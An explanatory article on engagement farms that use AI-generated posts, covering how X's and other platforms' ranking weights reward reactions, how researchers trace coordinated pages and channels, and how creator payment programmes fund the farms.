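# Engagement farming with synthetic content and its effect on recommendation signals

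## How recommenders use engagement, and what a farm exploits

Engagement farming means publishing posts mainly to collect reactions, which bring reach on social media platforms and money through advertising or the platforms' own payment programmes. An *engagement farm* is a person or group that does this in volume. Since text and image generators became widely available in 2022, many farms have taken up *synthetic content*, which is text, images, audio or video produced wholly or mainly by generative AI. Low-effort synthetic content produced in bulk is commonly called *AI slop*. A familiar example on Facebook is an AI-generated picture of a very old woman alone with a birthday cake, with a caption complaining that nobody has congratulated her. Thousands of people may reply with congratulations.

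Some reactions to such a picture come from people who believe it, enjoy it or want to complain about it. Others are *fake engagement*, meaning actions by bots, paid clickers or exchange groups (whose members agree to react to one another's posts) that do not express a person's own interest in the item. A platform's *recommender*, the system that chooses and orders what each user sees, treats *engagement signals*, which are recorded actions such as views, likes, comments, shares and watch time, as evidence of interest. What it learns from the signals on one post affects the feeds of people who never reacted to that post, so both kinds of reaction have effects well beyond the farm's own page.

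Engagement farming predates generative AI. In the early 2010s, click farms sold likes and followers, with workers tapping through banks of phones or long lists of accounts. In 2016, young people in Veles, in what is now North Macedonia, ran more than a hundred websites of invented or copied American political news. Their readers came from Facebook, and advertising networks paid for the visits. By December 2017, *engagement bait*, posts designed mainly to provoke reactions ("like if you agree", "tag a friend who does this"), had become such a nuisance that Facebook announced it would demote such posts. People had to write or steal the material for these posts and sites, and the same text or picture then appeared on many pages, where a platform could match the copies. Generative AI cut the cost of a new post to almost nothing and made posts easy to vary. A farm can now publish forty birthday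 pictures with forty different faces, and no two files will match.

### From a pool of posts to a ranking score

Platforms can't score every post for every user each time someone opens an app, so they select posts in stages. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article, describes four stages, based on an account by the researchers Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Moderation removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts the remaining posts, potentially millions, to about 500 that the user might want. Ranking gives each candidate a score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order to improve the list as a whole, for instance when one author holds all the top places. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walkthrough of the code of X (formerly Twitter), describes a re-ranking penalty that limits repeated posts from the same author within a short period. Such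 a penalty gives a farm a reason to spread its posts over many accounts.

To rank posts from a user's own connections, Meta says it gathers those from friends, followed Pages and joined Groups, then weighs thousands of signals to predict which the user will find most interesting. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed the system that X made public in 2023. It assembled roughly 1,500 candidate posts for each request, about half from accounts the user followed and the rest from elsewhere. X has since rebuilt the system around a model derived from its chatbot Grok, but it still draws on both sources. Because some candidates come from outside the user's network, a farm can enter a stranger's pool without having any followers.

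At the ranking stage a model estimates, for this user and this post, the probability of each action the platform tracks: that the user will like it, reply, share it, or ask to see less of its kind. The platform then combines the estimates into a single *ranking score*:

score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

or, in symbols, S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, with one term for each action. The probabilities are forecasts, and a model learns them from past behaviour. The weights are another matter. They set how much each action counts, and, as Li and Gao point out, that is a judgement by the platform, which its staff can easily change.

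When Twitter first published its code in 2023, CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* criticized the release because key parameters and model weights were absent or abstracted. In August 2026, X released far more, including the parameters that weight the different signals, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Several Slashdot commenters reasonably objected that nobody outside the company can check whether the live service runs the published code.

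Social Media Today listed the main weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. The negative weights were −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the *predicted probability* that a particular viewer will take that action, although the article describes the weights as points per action. A report weighted at −234 and predicted at one in ten thousand therefore takes only 0.023 off the score. Similarly, a farm that buys a thousand replies benefits only so far as they change the model's predictions for other people, rather than gaining five thousand points.

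The weights also change between releases. By late 2026 "not interested" was weighted at −55.72 and a like at 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model. One "not interested" therefore offset about 79 likes, slightly fewer than the 86 in August, even though its weight was more negative. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so comparing ratios is more useful than comparing the weights themselves.

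### A small example

This example uses the August 2026 weights to score two posts competing for one place in a user's feed. Post A is the birthday picture, and Post B is a retired electrician's explanation of why a circuit breaker keeps tripping. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity the sum includes only the listed actions.

| Action | Weight | Probability, post A | Adds to A | Probability, post B | Adds to B |
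|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 8% | 0.040 |
| Reply | 5 | 3% | 0.150 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0% | 0.000 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Score | | | 0.175 | | 0.115 |

Suppose most people who saw both posts would say they valued the electrician's more. Their likes, reposts and copied links also favor it. Post A still ranks higher, because one sentence of good wishes is easy to type and the formula gives it a lot of weight. The formula doesn't include which post people thought was worth their time.

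Small changes to the weights or the forecasts matter a great deal. With the reply weight of 13.5 that Twitter published in 2023, instead of 5, post A would have led by 0.430 to 0.158. Its lead of 0.060 disappears if the model puts the chance of a "not interested" tap about 0.14 percentage points higher for A than for B, a difference of one or two viewers in a thousand. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback in the 2023 code because it gave users a way to improve their own feeds. That weight also favours bait that draws comments while annoying hardly anybody, such as posts about lonely grandmothers, over bait that draws the same comments through a quarrel.

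A platform can also remove a term from the sum. Mick found labels in X's late-2026 code for posts that press people to reply, share or click. The company notes that for a post labelled as reply bait, "predicted replies are not counted". Under this rule, Post A's score would drop from 0.175 to 0.025, well below the electrician's. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live because one switch is missing from the public code. The rule can also only work on posts that the labelling system catches.

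Whatever its weights, the formula has a property that Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. Because the formula is a weighted sum, any action can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. At the August 2026 weights, ten units of predicted likes replace one unit of predicted replies; in 2023, it took twenty-seven. A post can therefore reach the top on a single kind of reaction. In their simulation of X, built on some 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between tweets linking to low-credibility sites and those linking to high-credibility sites, and sometimes widened it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes narrowed the gap considerably.

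They reason that replying takes thought, unlike liking, and their corpus gives this some support. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the total for low-credibility tweets and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. But farmed posts attract replies such as "Happy birthday" and "Amen", which take about as much thought as a like. A rule that treats every reply as a sign of reflection would therefore fail to catch post A.

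### How reactions become training data

The forecasts come from logs of users' past behaviour. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of over 180 papers, describes a *feedback loop* with three stages. The platform collects data on how users behave. A model learns from the data to predict what each user will do with each item. The platform then uses the predictions to make recommendations, which shape the behaviour it collects next.

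The log is not a random sample, because the recommender selected which posts each person would see. A post it never showed has no likes, whether or not people would have liked it. A post near the top of the screen gets clicks partly because of its position. Items with an early lead gather more data, count for more in training and so get recommended again, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "the rich get richer".

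A farm enters this loop at the collection stage and can affect recommendations in two ways. Its fake reactions can immediately change how a post is ranked. The ranking model in the 2023 code included a post's engagement history among its several thousand inputs, so existing reactions could raise the engagement it predicted from the next viewer. Fake reactions also have a slower effect through training. The next version of the model learns what people respond to from every logged reaction, and it can apply what it learns to similar posts and users. The log records fake and sincere likes in the same format, so fake likes count unless the platform removes them first.

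### What behaviour can and cannot show about preference

Platforms rely on this log because people produce behavioural data simply by using the product, in enormous quantities and within seconds of a post going up. "Engagement is easy to measure," as the researcher Ziv Epstein puts it in *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). A service funded by advertising also has a direct interest in engagement, since people who stay longer see more advertisements.

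Asking users for their opinions is slower than recording their engagement, and it interrupts them. YouTube and Facebook have both surveyed samples of users about what they were shown, but even a large survey covers only a small fraction of the posts that a feed has to order. Volunteered opinions are also a biased measure. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that compared the ratings people gave to items they chose with ratings of randomly selected items. The distributions differed because people tend to rate what they already like, along with the occasional item they find especially good or bad.

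Epstein and his colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, then scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed and algorithmic "For You" feed against the answers. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds ranked by values they had chosen, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement feeds. The first finding suggests that engagement works against people's values, while the second suggests that it carries almost no information about them. Either would make engagement a poor proxy for values. Neither finding shows that users would rather not have seen the posts, since people's stated values don't establish what they think of a particular post.

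There is still a respectable case for relying on behaviour. People flatter themselves in surveys, and someone who claims to want documentaries but watches wrestling every night has revealed something by watching. Brown responds with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what a person wants and what that person, on reflection, wants to want. Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate these reflective wants because they rely on uninformative behavioural signals. "Uninformative" seems too strong, since past clicks predict future clicks well enough to run a business on. But clicks are weak evidence of what a person would endorse, and they can't settle whether a feed should serve what people click on or what they would endorse.

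For studying farms, it is enough to say that a log entry records an account taking a certain action on an item the system presented to it. On its own, the entry doesn't show whether a person was using the account or, if so, why they acted, whether they were glad afterwards, or whether they knew an image was AI-generated.

### Two questions to ask of every post

Because of that last gap, any study of farming has to distinguish who or what made a post from who or what reacted to it. Either can be a person or a machine, and all four combinations are possible.

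| | Human engagement | Fake engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **Human content** | A baker posts a photograph of her own bread, and customers like it. | A singer uploads a song he recorded himself and pays a click farm to play it. |
| **Synthetic content** | A page posts a generated picture of a wood-carver beside his sculpture, and people who take it for real praise his skill. | An uploader publishes hundreds of generated songs and has bots stream them. |

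Recommenders are designed for ordinary cases like the baker's. The singer's song is legitimate, but the record of interest in it is false. A detector for AI-generated music would not flag the song, because the evidence is in the timing of the plays, the histories of the accounts that played it and the links between those accounts. The platform can remove the false plays from the public count and the training data, and leave the song up.

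The wood-carver's case is the reverse. Real people pressed "like", so a search for bots finds nothing, and deleting their likes would falsify an accurate record of what they did. The picture needs testing instead. The possible remedies are to label the picture or the page behind it, rank it lower, or end payments. This case also raises a question that the singer's does not, which is how much a recommender should learn from approval that people gave under a false impression. The streamed songs need tests of both the engagement and the content, because they could pass one set and fail the other.

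Real farms span more than one cell. A farm may buy the first few hundred reactions to a post and get the next hundred thousand from the public, so the same post has both fake and real engagement. Likes traded in an exchange group count as fake engagement even though real people give them, because members are keeping a bargain rather than showing interest in the post. Comments are the hardest to classify. When *coordinated accounts*, meaning accounts under common direction that present themselves as independent, post machine-written replies beneath a picture, each reply is both synthetic content and fake engagement. An investigator who counts it as only one will undercount the other.

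## Tracing a farm from its posts to its operators

Only the platform can see which accounts log in from the same device or collect money through the same bank. Outside investigators work from what a farm publishes. They look for repeated captions, images or scripts, group the accounts that share them, check each group for signs of a common operator, and then try to determine the operation's purpose. DiResta and Goldstein (2024) followed roughly this method in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, the first systematic account of farming with AI images. They studied 125 Facebook Pages (public profiles for businesses, bands and hobbyists) that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median Page had 81,000 followers.

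### From a repeated caption to a group of accounts

Many farmed pictures used the same captions. Old people, amputees and infants appeared above the words "No one ever blessed me", and imaginary craftsmen appeared beside their work with "Made it with my own hands". One Page used the craftsman's line on a picture of Jesus as a crab and collected 209,000 reactions. DiResta and Goldstein searched for such phrases in CrowdTangle, a tool that Meta has since closed, and found more Pages using them. For each Page, they checked which Pages shared its posts, who co-owned its Groups and which Pages Facebook suggested beside it. They also found leads in their own feeds and got others from Facebook users who hunt for AI images.

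The researchers judged by eye whether a Page's pictures were synthetic. Some pictures had obvious mistakes, such as a figure with three hands. Others came in runs of one style, such as a few dozen snow carvings followed by a few dozen watermelon carvings. A single AI image was not enough for a Page to be included in the study.

Searching for an exact phrase fails once a language model rewords every caption. In *Slopaganda*, Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) measured similarity instead. They started from Canadian Reporter, a YouTube channel that fact-checkers had already documented, and searched YouTube for its video titles. The searches found more than 1,000 channels, of which 35 used nearly the same phrasing as the first. After removing channels that were plausibly authentic or covered other subjects, the team had 20 that all promoted Alberta's secession from Canada and had nearly 40 million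 views in total. To map the titles these channels shared, they required a Levenshtein similarity of at least 0.90, meaning that two titles could differ by at most about one character in ten. This high threshold keeps out unrelated channels but misses any farm that rewords its titles more thoroughly.

### Checking for a common operator

Similar posts only suggest that accounts belong to the same group, so the next evidence comes from the accounts' histories. Facebook lists a Page's former names, and 50 of the 125 Pages had changed theirs, often from an unrelated subject. One had belonged to a touring band since 2011 and had a steady following of about 9,400. On December 29, 2023, it became "Life Nature" and began posting AI images. It gained about 300,000 followers in the week from December 31, and the band's booking agent said the Page had been hacked.

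On some renamed Pages, the followers arrived before any post that could have attracted them, which suggests that somebody bought the followers. The evidence is less clear for "Life Nature", because its second post under the new name drew more than 32,000 likes and 17,000 comments, so some of its new followers may have been real people.

Declared locations and affiliations can link Pages. Six Pages with over 400,000 followers named the same "Pil&Pet Corporation" in their introductions, and all six had managers in Armenia, Georgia and the United States. Batches of changes are stronger evidence of a shared operator than single changes. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, traced 340 Pages, largely operated from Vietnam, whose owners created and renamed them in synchronized groups.

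Posting hours can help locate accounts that hide where they are run from. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) linked 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts by their shared format, captions and typing mistakes. The accounts addressed Canadians about the trade war with the United States, using stolen footage of real influencers with AI voices and redrawn lips. Their posting and registration times did not fit North America, and activity dropped during the night in East and Southeast Asia. The only other clues to a country were Chinese-language settings or a registration in China on some accounts. Posting hours can at best narrow the search to a band of time zones, and anyone with a scheduling tool can shift them.

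Links are often more telling. The spam Pages in DiResta and Goldstein's sample usually put a web address in the first comment under a picture, so Pages with nothing else in common could link to the same site. In March 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) described a Bulgarian network of Facebook groups that all led to one website carrying paid advertising. The sites may also have few owners. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reported that fewer than 300 operators ran most of the French-language AI news sites found so far, an average of more than 25 sites each.

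A coincidence is stronger evidence when the investigator searched fewer accounts to find it. *The Infinite Slop Machine* (Neylan, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) traced 29 YouTube channels posting AI-generated geopolitical news. Nine of them had names ending in "Hub" or "Updates" and had opened between June and August 2025, five of them on the same day, June 23. If nine unrelated people each opened a channel on a random day in those 92 days, the chance of any five sharing a day would be about one in 570,000. Among a hundred unrelated channels, one such set of five would turn up on average, so a match found by searching that many would mean little. The shared date is strong evidence here because the researchers had already grouped the channels by name.

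The researchers' case for the other 20 channels, which covered Canada, is weaker. Their strongest indicator was that all 20 opened in 2025, but a channel devoted to that year's tariff dispute would probably have opened then whoever ran it. Many of the videos also had a watermark from InVideo, a commercial video generator, but using the same supplier doesn't connect the channels to one another.

### Sorting operations by purpose

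DiResta and Goldstein sorted the Pages they studied by conduct. They called a Page *spam* if it posted low-effort material at high frequency and either lured people to an outside site or had inauthentic follower growth. They called it a *scam* if it had been stolen, sold or exchanged in a way that deceived its followers, if it claimed a false identity, or if it sold products that did not exist. "Other creators" posted unlabelled AI images just as often but showed no clear evidence of manipulation. The categories do not specify motive, which is sensible because the researchers interviewed no operators.

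A Page can also change category. 404 Media's *Facebook's Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam*, published in March 2024, described Pages that at first seemed to exist only to gain followers and later began sending those followers to websites full of advertisements.

Political posts make purpose harder to judge, because posts that provoke anger can earn money as well as votes. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2026) covers a commercial network in Sri Lanka that posted anti-migrant material aimed at the United Kingdom. The operators of the 340 Facebook pages reused one invented story for politicians from opposing parties, which suggests they weren't trying to help either side. The network Steel studied also contradicted itself. It made six videos from one clip of the same influencer, who says in one that Canada's economy is collapsing and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States.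 But Steel found no visible way for that network to make money, and its purpose remains unknown.

The Alberta channels show how misleading content alone can be. Ross and colleagues used language models to classify one-minute video segments from these channels and from channels run by real Albertan secessionists. The suspect channels portrayed Alberta as unfairly treated in 65% of the relevant segments, compared with 40% for the real secessionists, and favoured joining the United States in 7%, compared with 0.6%. The team thought political influence was a plausible aim but left the question open. Chris Ross told The Tyee for *Dishonest Online Campaign Support Alberta Separatism* (2026) that he could not rule out "clickbait and engagement farming for profit".

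Within a week, The Big Story's *The real cost of foreign slopaganda on Canadian democracy* (2026), a podcast episode with Ross as a guest, attributed the videos to "faceless, Dutch content creators". Researchers at the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) later found no evidence of a covert American or Russian campaign to influence opinion on secession. A commercial motive now looks much more likely than a political one, though Dutch creators could have had a political client. A farm that made more of whatever got clicks would also arrive at the extreme framing that had suggested a political motive.

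### Whether the feed spread the posts

Farmed pictures reached many people who had never followed the Pages behind them. Facebook's list of its 20 most viewed posts for the third quarter of 2023 included an AI-generated picture of a kitchen, which had 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions. The Page that posted it had switched from cooking to generated kitchens. According to Meta's reports, recommended posts from sources that users were not connected to rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. After DiResta and Goldstein clicked on a few AI images, their own feeds filled with them. Two colleagues had seen such images in their feeds before the investigation began.

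From this the researchers "suspect" that Facebook's ranking promoted the pictures because people were likely to react to them. That fits how ranking scores work, but the researchers inferred the cause without testing it. The rise to 24% covers every recommended post, including ordinary human photographs and videos. It shows that Facebook was showing people more posts of all kinds from accounts they did not follow, but it can't show that AI pictures did better than human ones among those posts. To find out, someone would have to compare AI and human pictures with similar subjects and early reactions, and measure how often the feed offered each to people who did not follow the source. Researchers outside Meta could not even see the view counts of most posts.

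### From Facebook Pages to video accounts

By 2025 researchers were also finding farms in short video. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, coined the term "agentic AI accounts" for accounts that use generative tools to automate their posts and test what will spread. A first study, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), counted an account as agentic if its last ten posts were all synthetic. Of 140 different AI videos in the study's TikTok search results, 121 came from such accounts. The ten-post rule detects heavy use of AI but doesn't establish automation, since a person who made and posted every AI clip manually would also meet it.

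For a larger study that December, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) used TikTok's recommender to find the accounts. They trained a new profile by watching a few dozen AI videos. On three days in July and August, they scrolled its feed for two hours, watching apparent AI posts to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. They found 383 accounts in the viewing history and monitored 354 of them daily from August 13 to September 13, 2025.

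The 354 accounts had 4.5 billion views and 43,798 posts. The study's summary dates them all to the monitoring month, but according to the detailed results, only 9,898 were posted that month and the rest were older. About 65% of the accounts were created in 2025, and 78.5% showed no sign of having posted anything other than AI content. On Facebook, farms had often taken over or renamed Pages that already had an audience. A farm has less need for an existing audience on a platform that shows newcomers' videos to strangers, which may be why most of these operators started new accounts.

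The sampling affected what the researchers found. They ran the profile from Italy, and 21.6% of the accounts had Italian as their language. Watching a video also led TikTok to recommend more like it, so sexualized women were prominent in the sample partly because of how the researchers trained the feed. The totals for these 354 accounts can't be scaled up to TikTok as a whole.

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026, describes 26 channels in English and Russian that mixed real reports on the war in Ukraine and other conflicts with invented events. One video falsely reported that the port of Mykolaiv had been completely destroyed. There is good evidence that the channels had a common source. Some videos on one channel still carried another channel's branding, and eight channels stopped posting at the same time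 and later resumed together. On at least one channel, the video descriptions still contained a language model's suggestions for further edits.

The figure of nearly two billion views is best read as an upper limit on the audience that the 26 channels drew with AI-made news. It covers each channel's whole life, and several channels are years older than the operation, the oldest dating from 2007. DFRLab's researchers think the operators may have repurposed these older channels, so some of the views could belong to whatever they showed before. A single channel accounts for over a billion of the views, which leaves less than a billion for the other 25. The researchers also did not explain how they found the 26 channels, so nobody can tell how many similar ones they missed.

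### Trying variants until one catches on

A farm that can make a video in minutes does not need to know what people will like, because it can publish many versions of a post and wait for the recommender to promote one. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* compares this method to guessing a four-digit PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on until one works.

Posting more often raises the chance of a hit. If each post independently has a probability p of taking off, the chance that at least one of n posts does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 200, someone who posts once a day for 31 days has about a 14% chance of a hit, and someone who posts twelve times a day has about 84%. A person who films and edits each video can't make twelve a day, but a farm can, and it loses almost nothing when a post fails.

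A farm can read its view counts and make more of whatever did best, whereas a wrong guess at a PIN reveals nothing about the right one. Stanusch and colleagues found that most of the videos on the ten most viewed accounts came from the same prompt or a slightly edited one. One creator joined two versions of the same plot, in which a cat rescues children buried under cement, to reach the minimum length for payment. Operators can also spread variants over several channels. In July 2025, DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* identified three channels that had each uploaded a video with the same title, about Prime Minister Mark Carney in tears, within a few days of one another. The scripts differed only in wording, and the most successful version had 220,000 views.

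In posting data, this strategy appears as steady output with very uneven view counts. One TikTok account in the AI Forensics sample uploaded 187 videos in the month, only one of which passed 10,000 views. The most viewed account gained 98 million views, and none of the ten most viewed accounts was among the ten that uploaded most. Across the active accounts, the correlation between uploads and views was 0.20, so differences in output account for about 4% of the variation in views (0.20 squared).

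The correlation can't show whether an account would have gained by posting more, because it compares accounts with different subjects and styles. Human creators also get uneven results, so uneven results alone do not identify a farm. Long runs of near-copies posted with machine-like regularity are better evidence, particularly when the whole run switches to a new subject at once.

Several of the war-news channels switched in this way, covering Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then moving together to Ukraine and in some cases on to Iran. DFRLab's researchers interpreted this as a test of which themes drew the most engagement. But the news was also shifting, and an ordinary newsroom would have followed it. If the operators were testing themes, each switch should have followed a change in the channels' own view counts, but the researchers did not publish a comparison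 of view counts and switches.

### Where tracing goes wrong

Most samples of farms start from posts that somebody noticed. DiResta and Goldstein found theirs through frequently repeated captions and their own feeds, and TikTok's recommender had shown every account in the AI Forensics study at least once. These samples largely miss farms that failed, so they overstate average reach. The 340 Facebook pages that Lavigne and colleagues traced as a network had a median of 11,000 followers, compared with 81,000 in the 2024 study. The operations and years differ, but following connections should produce a lower median than following popularity. DFRLab's network included a channel with thirteen subscribers, which nobody would have picked out on its own. Listing every account in a network, including the failures, therefore gives a fairer average, though investigators still noticed the network because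 part of it succeeded.

Independent creators can look coordinated because they copy the same template. Stanusch and colleagues examined Yapper.so, a website that sells access to video generators and ready-made prompts for "viral" clips. Two customers who choose the same prompt will publish nearly the same video without knowing of each other. Trends have a similar effect: 22 accounts in the sample specialized in scenes of a young woman in a crowded metro carriage. According to The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026), a Facebook page called "AU News Today" began publishing Australian political stories in February 2026 that mirrored pages the news agency AFP had already exposed. The exposed operators might have started again, or a competitor might have copied a formula that worked.

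For each sign of common operation, it helps to write down how unrelated accounts could have come to share it.

| Shared sign | Possible explanation without a common operator |
|---|---|
| Caption, format or subject | Both follow a trend or use one catalogue of prompts |
| Watermark of a video tool | Both are customers of the same company |
| Typing mistake | One copied the other's text |
| Another channel's logo in the video | One took the other's file |
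| Linked website | The site pays outsiders to send it visitors |
| Renaming or pausing on the same days | A platform rule or outage affected both |

Two signs that accounts share an operator are little better than one if the same innocent explanation covers both. For example, unrelated accounts might share a caption and a format because their operators used the same prompt catalogue. A shared caption and a simultaneous pause in posting are far better evidence, because it would take two separate coincidences to explain them innocently.

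A comparison group guards against the same error. Ross and colleagues plotted their suspect channels beside those of real secessionists, who talk about the same events and share many opinions. The suspect channels clustered together, with a narrow vocabulary and videos of nearly uniform length and speaking pace, while the real channels were spread out. A shared template could explain that difference but shared politics could not, so the plot is stronger evidence of mass production than of a single owner.

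Finally, investigators can mistake the use of AI for deception. In their first study, Stanusch and colleagues found a TikTok video of a huge explosion, presented as real footage from Iran. The clip came from a YouTube channel devoted to AI explosions, whose creator had disclosed that it was synthetic in the description, the hashtags and a label. The people who reposted the clip were the ones who made it deceptive. In the larger TikTok sample, creators had disclosed the use of AI, by label or otherwise, in about 42% of the AI posts.

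Deceptive operations can also put real people on screen. Five of the Alberta channels used human presenters, one of them a voice actor in Pennsylvania who claimed to have spoken to people in towns across British Columbia. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, describes a business built on such performances, in which "ghost creators" reach millions of Americans with nearly identical political videos. A detector that looks for generated faces would miss them, but comparing the scripts would catch them. The scripts also first exposed the Alberta channels, when one presenter called the Alberta Prosperity Project the "Atlanta prosperity project" and another voice read out the stage direction "cough".

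## Working out who pays and whether farming is profitable

Most of the operations traced so far seem to have been run for money, but their posts rarely show who paid them. Farms have five main sources of income, and many use several at once.

| Source of income | Who pays | What the farm has to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bonuses and advertising shares | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X | Views that meet the programme's conditions |
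| Advertising on an outside site | Advertisers, through an automated exchange | Visitors who leave the platform for the site |
| Product sales and scams | Buyers, or a merchant who pays commission | Purchases |
| Sale or rental of accounts | Another operator | Followers, and sometimes a place in a payment programme |
| Courses | People who hope to run farms | A convincing story of success |

### Facebook's creator bonus in 2024

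Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, reported for 404 Media that Facebook itself was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI pictures. The creators had learned the trade from YouTube videos and guides sold on Telegram. Facebook paid them through its Performance bonus, which was open to invited accounts and paid out when their posts did well.

One teacher, Gyan Abhishek, showed his YouTube viewers pictures of starving people covered in insects. He said Facebook paid $100 per 1,000 likes, and that a picture with 700 likes "must have earned $100". At that rate, it would have earned $70. Futurism quoted another YouTuber who put the rate at $3 to $10 per 1,000 likes, at which the same picture would have earned about $2 to $7.

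People who teach farming have a reason to exaggerate what it pays. Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* describes somewhat better evidence, an earnings page that one spammer displayed on a podcast, which showed $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves. But he chose what to display, and some posts in the scheme earned only a few cents. Koebler also ran his own page using prompts from the tutorials, and Willison (2024) notes that it was unsuccessful. One failed page is weak evidence, but Koebler had no course to sell and so lacked the teachers' reason to exaggerate.

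Meta replied that many of the pictures broke no rules, and that the programme was working as intended as long as nobody used bots to boost their reach. It was therefore willing to pay for synthetic content that real people liked.

### What Facebook pays for now

Meta has since merged the bonus into a new programme, Facebook Content Monetization, which began in October 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that it would replace the Performance bonus and two video advertising schemes over the following year. In March 2026 it was still open only to invited accounts. The explanation of payments that Facebook (2026) gave that month amounts to this formula:

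earnings = (qualified views ÷ 1,000) × earnings rate

A *qualified view* lasts at least five seconds and does not repeat an earlier view by the same person in the same session. Videos shorter than ten seconds earn nothing. The pay rate can rise with watch time and varies with the viewer's region. Cinque (2026) points out in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* that creators can look up their own rate, but Meta does not disclose how it weighs these factors.

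Likes and comments now affect earnings mainly through reach. A picture that most people scroll past within five seconds earns little, even if many tap "like". Of the nearly $3 billion that Facebook paid creators in 2025, 60% went to Reels, its short videos. Farms therefore had a financial reason to move from pictures to video, apart from the improvement in video generators.

The new programme has not kept out invented news. In May 2026, a Filipino Facebook page posted AI clips of a newsreader announcing school grants that did not exist, and the clips drew more than 1.5 million views. Docot (2026), in *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program*, found active monetization status on at least five other pages that fact-checkers at VERA Files had repeatedly flagged for disinformation. Two had held that status since 2019, and Docot concludes that Meta had gone on paying them. That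 is likely but not certain, because the status shows only that a page can earn, and Meta may have withheld money for particular posts.

### How X, YouTube and TikTok pay

When X began paying creators in 2023, it shared revenue from ads in the replies to their posts, according to TechSpot, so creators could earn money from long arguments under their posts. By mid-2024, people in Vietnam were programming AI bots to collect likes and a share of the revenue, according to Sherwood News' *Meta, like Twitter, is also paying people to generate AI slop*.

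In January 2026, X stopped using total engagement to calculate payments, as PPC Land reported. It began counting how often a post appeared in the main feed of a Premium subscriber, someone who pays X a monthly fee. Subscribers on dearer plans counted for more, according to X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026), and X reserved the right to give long articles extra weight. The company did not publish an exact formula, but sharing out a pool in this way implies roughly:

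payment = pool × (creator's weighted impressions ÷ all creators' weighted impressions)

X ended that scheme on September 7, 2026. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* describes the replacement, which counts each Premium subscriber at most once per post, and only if at least half the post was visible in the main feed. Applicants need 500 verified followers and 500,000 impressions from verified users in the previous 90 days. X won't pay for copied or misleading posts, posts "created or posted using automated means", or posts that only coach people on how to earn from X. It also forbids members from repeatedly asking for likes and replies.

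A bot now needs its own subscription to fake a paid impression, which makes direct fraud much more expensive. Unsubscribed bots could still help indirectly by raising a post's ranking score with replies that X fails to filter out. It is also unclear whether the rule on automation covers every picture made from a prompt or only posts that a program publishes unattended.

YouTube gives creators 55% of the net advertising revenue from ordinary videos and 45% for Shorts. TikTok pays for original videos of at least a minute once they pass 1,000 qualified views in its main feed. Its payment formula includes watch time, completion, engagement, searches, location and advertising value, according to Cinque.

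### Income from outside the payment programmes

A farm that sends readers to its own website can earn advertising income without an invitation from Facebook, and would keep that income if its page lost creator payments. The 340 pages that Lavigne and colleagues traced published 355,296 posts from 2025 onwards, with 3,919 on the busiest day. The posts drew over 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 each. Google's advertising systems and other exchanges placed advertisements beside the invented stories, so companies and public bodies funded the network without knowing it.

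Other farms sell things, sometimes as a scam in which the buyer pays for something that doesn't exist. TikTok's affiliate programme pays a commission on sales of other people's products, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that sellers posting harmful material could get around its checks. The man behind a viral AI video of a kangaroo at an airport told the Washington Post that he had made $15,000 in commissions in three months, according to FlowingData's *Business of making AI slop videos*.

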